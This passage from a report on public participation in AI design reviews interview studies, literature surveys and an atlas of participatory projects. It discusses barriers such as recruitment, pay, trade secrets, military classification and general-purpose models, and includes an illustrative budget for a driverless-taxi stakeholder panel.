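For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three outside experts about public participation. The interviews took place between September 2022 and January 2023.

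The interviewees approved of participation, but most found it easier to list methods they had heard of than methods they had used. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, usually domain experts, about a product's design or usability. Groves and colleagues conclude that companies took up participation piecemeal and gave participants no power to make decisions.

An interviewee in one study brought back the results of a participatory project and was told to "go back and get a different answer". An interviewee in Kallina and colleagues' study described similar pressure to get the answers managers wanted. Such pressure would defeat the purpose of consulting stakeholders. Two anecdotes are not enough to tell how common it is, though they come from separate studies.

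Most interviewees wanted regulation to encourage participation, though one expected companies to look for ways around it. Two pointed to the American approval process for medical devices as a possible model, because it requires developers to involve patients. Kallina and colleagues propose a compulsory assessment at the very start of a project, in which the developer reports how it agreed on the system's objective with affected communities. This would come much earlier than the assessment under Article 27, and would require consultation.

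The twelve interviews conducted by Groves and colleagues cannot represent an industry. They sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted already had an interest in the subject. Others may not have mentioned projects their employers considered confidential. Participation was probably rare, since even sympathetic insiders knew of few examples, but it could have happened in teams those insiders never met.

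The interviews also took place before Anthropic and OpenAI ran their large public exercises. Participation may have become less rare since then, but both companies kept the power to decide, so the finding about decision power is more likely to still hold.

### AI agents for social good

More recent evidence concerns AI agents, which are closer to autonomous systems than much of the software in the earlier studies. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) reviewed 112 papers, most from 2023 or later, on agents meant for purposes such as disaster response, public health and government.

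A study of 112 papers recorded whether each paper named a place or population for its system, but did not measure whether stakeholders took part. Of these papers, 82 (73%) named neither, 16 made only a broad or global claim, and 14 named a specific country, city, region or group of people. None of the 47 papers on institutional and social goals, such as justice, education and decent work, named a specific place or group.

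Developers cannot involve affected people in designing a system until someone has decided who those people are. An agent that helps allocate public housing, for example, would have to follow different laws and serve different tenants in Nairobi and Vienna. A team that has chosen neither city can still consult housing experts, but it does not know which tenants to ask.

Only 28 papers (25%) reported any test or use outside a simulation, and five of these described use in the field. For the rest, nobody could yet observe whether people could correct the agent in practice. Nemkova and colleagues recommend that future papers state the community a system is for, stakeholders' role in defining the problem and overseeing the system, and how people can detect failures and contest decisions.

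The researchers took their data from titles and abstracts, so a paper that seems to leave out its setting may describe it, and the people consulted there, in the full text. Two language models did much of the sorting. The researchers checked by hand whether each paper named a place, so that figure is more reliable than the one for testing. On a sample that included many difficult cases, each model's labels for testing matched a human's only 70% of the time. Most of the papers were also academic proposals, and the systems they describe may have little in common with the agents companies now sell.

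### Projects chosen for their influence

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), published the same month, gives a much more favourable picture. It is an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, mainly in public, civic and humanitarian settings. Participants helped to formulate the problem in 85 of them and had a part in governance in 72. By contrast, Delgado and colleagues had found that participants shaped a system's scope and purpose in only 8 of 80 projects.

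Most of this gap probably comes from how the projects were chosen. The atlas includes only projects with a documented way for stakeholders to influence decisions, and ordinary user testing did not qualify. It therefore shows that early involvement is possible in many settings, from municipal registers of algorithms to language technology run by Indigenous communities. It cannot show how common such involvement is, and Mushkani warns against using it to estimate this. The searches were mainly in English and German, and four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the projects.

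Even in this favourable selection, participants seldom worked on the model. They helped train it in 16 projects and helped develop it in 9. This may be a sensible division of labour, in which communities set the aims and oversee the results while engineers do the technical work. But engineers may also have made value judgements, such as which mistakes the model should avoid most, without involving participants. The atlas records the stages at which people took part, but distinguishing these two cases would require comparing what participants asked for with what the engineers built.

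## Practical difficulties of running a participatory process

A developer that wants to share decisions with stakeholders still has to decide whom to invite, persuade them to come, explain the system to them and keep them involved until there is something to evaluate. Money solves some of these problems, but others can leave participants without influence whatever the budget.

### Deciding who is affected

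Developers have to choose participants before they know everything the system will do, so they can't be sure whom it will affect. A driverless taxi company will probably think of pedestrians, but perhaps not of the street musician whose usual spot becomes a pick-up point. Value sensitive design would count him as an indirect stakeholder, but that category includes nearly everyone in the city, so it does little to help the company decide whom to involve.

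Some people don't know that they are involved. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed twelve researchers, developers, activists and data workers who influence AI systems without a direct contract. A woman they call Fiona was paid to moderate online content and did not realise that her work was also training an AI system, so she would not have known that an invitation to "people who help train our AI" included her.

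Organisers who struggle to decide whom to invite can narrow the subject. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that the choice is much clearer in a field such as healthcare, where organisers can list medical staff, patient groups and communities that the health system has treated badly. Organisers can also issue an open call, which lets people put themselves forward, but companies answer open calls too, as they did when California asked for comments on its driverless-car rules. There is little evidence yet that either remedy works.

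### Recruiting beyond convenient contacts

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants. Some projects used several methods. Twenty-two recruited through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups, 17 through advertisements, websites or social media, 10 through personal networks and 6 at events. Twenty-four projects involved people who would use the system, but only 14 involved people it would make decisions about. Only 17 of the 37 described how they had recruited every group, so more than 10 may have used personal networks.

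Kim and colleagues also interviewed five people who had run such projects, and all five relied heavily on people they already knew. Strangers often don't reply. One interviewee said a close colleague had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a collaboration. Another said that an unexpected offer of payment can look like odd marketing research, and that some communities distrust a university because of how it has treated them before.

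Educated, tech-savvy people often dominate projects that claim to represent a whole community, according to Bondre in a commentary for the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics. A taxi company that consulted mostly such people might hear a lot about its app and very little about blocked wheelchair ramps.

The usual remedy is to work with an organisation that the community already trusts. The interviewees found this effective, but such organisations have limited time and their own priorities, and their directors may not share their members' views. One interviewee made cold calls to avoid hearing from the same people with the same interests. Kim and colleagues also want researchers to publish their failures, including who refused to take part and why. Their own study had the problem it describes, since they approached ten researchers they already knew of and interviewed no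 community groups.

Another interviewee had left out a whole group of stakeholders because getting the approvals might have added years to the project. They regretted this and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That is right if the aim is to find faults, because one blind pedestrian is enough to reveal that a car is inaudible, but the company would be wrong to treat a lack of objections from a small sample as evidence that nobody else objects.

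### Unequal technical knowledge

Participants have to learn enough about a system to question it, and designers can't understand those questions without learning about participants' lives. *Power to the People?* calls this an "epistemic burden" on everyone involved, and warns that it can distort people's reasons for taking part. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees admitted that the team had none of the expertise needed to approach community members directly. Some teams had one group that met the community and another that built the software, so the engineers were fairly removed from decisions about whom to talk to and how.

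A researcher whom Ajmani and colleagues call Sean developed AI tools for farmers, who feared that new ideas would disrupt their way of working. He brought in agricultural extension workers, whose job is to advise farmers, as mediators. He then asked the farmers what they needed, gave them a model to try, improved it using their comments and eventually deployed it. Sean said the mediators helped, but there was no similar project without them for comparison.

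*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how mediators, the people who connect participants with engineers, struggle to fit messy discussions into the rigid data formats of machine learning. For example, a pedestrian's account of why she dreads a certain crossing might end up as a label on a video clip. The paper recommends teaching users about the system and setting up a way to deal with frustration and dissent.

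In *Participation in AI*, Prabhakar, Arora and Arora (2023) set a more modest goal, that each group should partly understand the others' skills and circumstances. They think participants can trust a process even if the system remains opaque and people take part unequally. Such trust may be enough for acceptance, but someone who trusts a system without understanding it will find it hard to notice when it goes wrong.

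How much participants need to learn depends on what they are deciding. An activist in Ajmani and colleagues' study said that nobody expects people to fully understand their kitchen appliances, because regulators and manufacturers are responsible for making them safe. A pedestrian on a taxi company's panel needs to know which parts of the car's behaviour the company could change and what each change would make worse, but doesn't need to know how a neural network works.

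### Time, pay and fatigue

Participation takes time that people could spend earning money or looking after their families. *Power to the People?* notes that the people organisers leave out are typically the worst off, including those who can't read well or have no time to look for such opportunities. Partner organisations also need money for their staff and the extra coordination.

Lack of time can also defeat measures meant to protect people. Katie, another of Ajmani and colleagues' interviewees, used to label data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. She said that most workers skip long consent forms because "time is money". She asked what her own work was for only when a task required her to tag photographs of border crossings.

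The company that hired Fiona had shown applicants mild samples, but she and her colleagues then had to moderate gruesome videos of the war in her home country, and they suffered nightmares and insomnia. By contrast, a mental health expert who annotates therapy sessions for an AI company can decline a distressing session and receive an easier one. She was one of the few data workers in the study who felt positive about her role, which is weak evidence that a right to refuse tasks helps.

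The standard remedies are fair pay, online meetings and flexible hours. Ajmani and colleagues paid each interviewee $25 for about an hour, and Kim and colleagues paid $50. These amounts may persuade someone to give an interview, but serving on a panel that follows a system through design and evaluation takes far more time.

### What one process might cost

Suppose a driverless taxi company sets up a panel for one city, with 36 affected people and 12 domain experts. They meet six times in a year, four times during design and twice during evaluation. Each meeting takes three hours, plus two hours for reading and travel, so each person gives 30 hours. All the figures below are assumptions, although the hourly pay matches what Kim and colleagues paid their interviewees.

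| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay | 48 people × 30 hours × $50 | $72,000 |
| Fares, childcare and interpreters | 48 people × 6 meetings × $60 | $17,280 |
| Partner organisations that help to recruit | 6 × $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Facilitators | 2 people × 18 days × $800 | $28,800 |
| Rooms and food | 6 meetings × $2,000 | $12,000 |
| Coordinator | 1 year | $120,000 |
| Engineer who builds prototypes and makes changes | 1 year | $250,000 |
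| **Total** | | **$530,080** |

Participants' pay is less than 14% of the total, so halving it to $25 an hour would save only 7% and might drive away the people who are hardest to recruit. Cutting the engineer would save 47%, but nobody would then have time to act on what the participants said. Finance departments would still be tempted to do it, because the meetings would look the same to an outsider.

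How large an expense half a million dollars is depends on who pays. It comes to about $118 per car across Waymo's fleet of 4,488. For Amsterdam, which spent about €500,000 on all of Smart Check, a similar panel would have roughly doubled the project's cost.

### Choices already made

Participants who join a project late can comment only on decisions that have not yet been made. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), interviewees from industry, the public sector and universities reported that constraints imposed from above largely determined who took part and what they could discuss. The people who ran the projects often wanted to give participants power but also had to meet deadlines.

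Programs that recommend songs, videos and products are a familiar example. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, describe how designers spot an opportunity, test their idea on existing data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then try it on the public while measuring clicks, viewing time or purchases. Users therefore mostly evaluate other people's designs, through measures the designers chose. A user who wishes she spent less time watching videos can't express this by clicking on them.

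The obvious remedy is to involve people while the project's purpose is still undecided, or to let them start it. Kim and colleagues' tables offer a little evidence that this gives participants more power. Kim and colleagues rated each project on a scale from consulting participants to letting them own the design process. At least some participants reached ownership in three of the five projects that participants initiated, compared with five of the 24 that researchers initiated. Two projects appear in both groups, and the numbers are far too small to rule out chance. Communities that start projects may also be unusually well organised.

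### Trade secrets and classified systems

Companies keep their software, data and test results from competitors, so outsiders may have to judge a system by what the company chooses to show them. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) list intellectual property as one reason why long-term partnerships with stakeholders can be impossible. Suresh and colleagues give the example of credit card fraud detection software. Competing financial firms tend to evaluate such systems privately, so a customer whose card is wrongly blocked sees only that the payment has failed.

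Suresh and colleagues suggest gathering evidence from outside. In their hypothetical example, people from groups at high risk of having payments wrongly refused could make test payments, the public could report problems to a hotline, and working groups of customers and advocates could look for patterns and issue guidance through the card industry's existing security council. Outsiders can learn a lot without seeing any code. Blind pedestrians can stand at a kerb and test whether they hear a taxi coming, but to learn that next month's software update will make it quieter, they need someone with access to the company. METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring suggests that such access can uncover gaps.

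Military classification is a harder obstacle, because a government may keep even the existence of a weapon secret, and participants who talk about it may go to prison. Published accounts of outsiders helping to design classified weapons are hard to find, so it is difficult to tell how often outsiders take part or whether their involvement helps.

There are two partial remedies. Researchers can ask the public about imaginary systems, as they did with the Australian submarine and drone, but the participants never learn whether the real weapon matches their answers. Alternatively, the government can give a few outsiders security clearance, which TNO's proposed team of stakeholders would presumably need. Cleared outsiders could check the actual weapon, but they could not tell the public what they found. A government is also unlikely to clear the people who live where it expects to use the weapon.

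### Changes after the last meeting

Consultation usually ends while the system is still changing. Three of the five people Kim and colleagues interviewed said the algorithms they had made for nonprofits were no longer in use. Researchers had finished their projects and moved to other universities, or the nonprofit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. One interviewee said there is little funding for maintaining such systems.

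The interviewees favoured long partnerships, in which a senior researcher stays in touch with an organisation while students come and go. They said one nonprofit never used the algorithm in its daily work, but the research still helped with its administration. But such partnerships are hard to keep up. One broke down just before the organisation was due to start using the algorithm, although its chief executive had been very enthusiastic at first.

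Commercial products tend to have the opposite problem, because the system stays in use after the partnership ends. Sloane and colleagues explain that a company may pay for consultation early on but then expect to take the product into new markets at no extra cost. The early participants' advice becomes less relevant with each new setting. For example, a panel in Phoenix could approve a self-driving taxi that the company later introduces in a city where pedestrians walk in the road when snow blocks the pavement.

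A company could agree in advance to recall the panel whenever it raises the cars' speed, enters a new area or replaces the main software. Under the budget assumptions above, two meetings a year, with a quarter of the coordinator's and the engineer's time, would cost about $136,000. A company under pressure could drop this promise unless a regulator had made it a condition of the permit.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

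All these difficulties grow when a system has no single purpose. Foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents, are general models that other developers adapt to many uses. Suresh and colleagues argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much influence affected communities can have over such models.

One difficulty is that participation depends on local knowledge, which is of little use when the questions are universal. For example, a schoolteacher asked whether it matters more that a language model is respectful or that it conveys clear intentions could only guess, because she doesn't know what people will use the model for. If she were asked about a tutoring program for her own classroom, she could explain which pupils would copy its answers and which would be too shy to correct it.

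Participatory processes are also hard to run because a few large organisations control the models and have little incentive to share that control. An advisory board could criticise the company in public, and a company has less reason to work with affected people to find harms if it is not liable for what others do with its model. The draft SAFE AI Act would change this incentive by making developers liable for some of those harms.

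Conflicting requests are probably a bigger obstacle than money. If a company ran the process budgeted above in 20 fields, such as medicine and education, in each of 10 countries, the 200 panels would cost about $106 million. Elmqvist and colleagues put the cost of training the largest foundation models at more than a billion dollars. But the 9,600 participants would all be making requests about one model, and a change that suited nurses in Kenya might annoy lawyers in France. Each panel would have a tiny share of the influence, and the company would have to choose between their requests.

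Suresh and colleagues therefore propose two layers on top of the foundation. The "subfloor" serves one field and belongs to bodies such as nonprofits, unions or local governments. The "surface" is a single use in a single place. In their example, hospitals want software that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. Patient organisations from different communities pool recordings of their members' accents and dialects, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and test it regularly for the errors that worry them most. Each hospital then decides with its patients whether to use the software.

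This is a sensible way to give people questions they can answer, and it saves each hospital from starting again. But nobody has tested it. The patient organisations would still depend on a base model that its developer could alter without asking them. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a subfloor with a very broad remit could centralise power again, and that the layers make it harder to say who is responsible for harm. The proposal doesn't suit a general-purpose agent that visits websites at random, because nobody knows in advance which field it will enter.

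Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, are more optimistic. They find that companies building commercial AI centralise development, deal with publics they can calculate, and tend to value public input for its usefulness. Community projects distribute development, work with people who identify themselves as having a stake, and value public input for its own sake. They do not see these tensions as inevitable. Commercial AI spread across the world because investors paid for the infrastructure, and Young and colleagues think participation could spread too if someone paid for infrastructure to support it.

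*Power to the People?* describes a machine translation project for African languages in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online, voted on meeting agendas, and moved freely between tasks such as collecting texts and building models. They produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. Despite the project's size, everyone knew what the system was for and could judge the quality of translations into their own language, whereas participants in the design of a general-purpose model have neither advantage.

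### Participation washing and co-option

Some critics think that a poor process can be worse than none. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation calls an arrangement participatory to hide that it exploits people or gives them no real say. They point out that many people already take part in AI by labelling images, solving the puzzles that websites use to detect bots, or simply being online, often without consent or pay. More than 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped to check the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, which researchers used to train image recognition, but this work gave them no say in what anyone built with the collection.

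Making consultation compulsory does not necessarily help. Sloane and colleagues observe that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, the experts may hold the workshops and ignore what people say. They recommend treating participation as work that deserves consent and compensation, designing each consultation for its setting, and keeping a public database of failed projects so that others can learn from them. They do not report any trial of these recommendations.

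Sincere participation can also serve people other than the participants. *Power to the People?* calls this co-option and gives the example of British colonial administrators in the 1920s, who ruled through local chiefs and so claimed legitimacy for decisions they still made themselves. The African translation project faces a modern version of this risk because its volunteers share their data. A large company could use the data to improve a commercial product and give the speakers of those languages nothing in return.

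In ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build speech recognition. They refused to give the recordings to outside companies and wrote rules requiring any technology made from them to directly benefit Māori people. Refusing gave them control because companies wanted the recordings and could not easily get such data elsewhere. A pedestrian who walks out of a workshop run by a self-driving taxi company has no such leverage, because the company can run its cars on her streets without her participation.

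Even a limited consultation can reveal faults. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise, yet its warning about discrimination led the city to remove some variables from Smart Check. A process can therefore improve the design even if it is unfair to its participants. But it can weaken human control if a regulator or the public watches the system less closely because a powerless panel approved it. Publishing what participants asked for, and what the developer did about each request, would make it harder to use the panel's approval to avoid scrutiny.

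### Barriers that practitioners cannot remove

A well-meaning project team could carry out most of the remedies so far, but the people Ajmani and colleagues interviewed doubted that this would be enough. Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs. People must first be informed, then consent, and then have agency, the capacity to shape what comes of their participation.

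The interviewees repeatedly had trouble with even basic forms of participation, such as informing people and asking for their consent. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that companies trained language models on her online community's discussions, but she could refuse only by leaving the community. Maddie, a researcher who used public datasets, wrote articles to tell people what was happening to their data, but this felt hollow to her because she could not know whether the articles reached them. She thought it was impossible to ask every person for consent unless websites provided a way to do it. Sabrina believed that websites already could, but didn't because no law required it.

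Ajmani and colleagues conclude that the ideals of participation are "structurally unachievable in the status quo". Twelve interviews are weak evidence for such a broad claim. They recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where frustrated people may be more likely to respond. They also count themselves among the well-intentioned practitioners they describe. Moreover, an employer can do better under present conditions, as the case of the expert who could decline distressing sessions shows.

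The interviewees' explanation is still plausible because it fits what happened elsewhere. San Francisco's firefighters spent years complaining to taxi companies and regulators, but got the power to clear an area only when state law gave it to them. A structural barrier can therefore be removed, but usually not by the project team, so it would be unfair to judge a team's sincerity by whether it has done so.

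### Which difficulties weaken control

Recruitment, pay, fatigue and unequal knowledge are mainly reasons why involvement is expensive. A taxi company with an unlimited budget for its panel could pay people properly, search for months for those who are hard to reach, hire mediators and teach everyone what they need to know. These problems reduce human control when a company spends too little on them, because its cars cannot respond to the reasons of people who never came or could not follow the discussion. Deciding who is affected is only partly a matter of money, since no budget lets a company foresee everyone its cars will affect.

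The same budget would not help a panel if it met after the company had fixed the design, saw only the test results the company had selected, or had no say when the company replaced the software the following month. These difficulties weaken human control because they stop participants' knowledge from affecting what the system does. Participation washing has the same effect and also conceals it. With a general-purpose model, participants' knowledge has little influence from the start, because so many people have a claim on one system that a single developer controls.

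Removing these obstacles can be cheap. A company can show a panel its failed tests, or wait for the panel's agreement before an update, for much less than it costs to recruit 48 people, but it gives up the freedom to decide alone.
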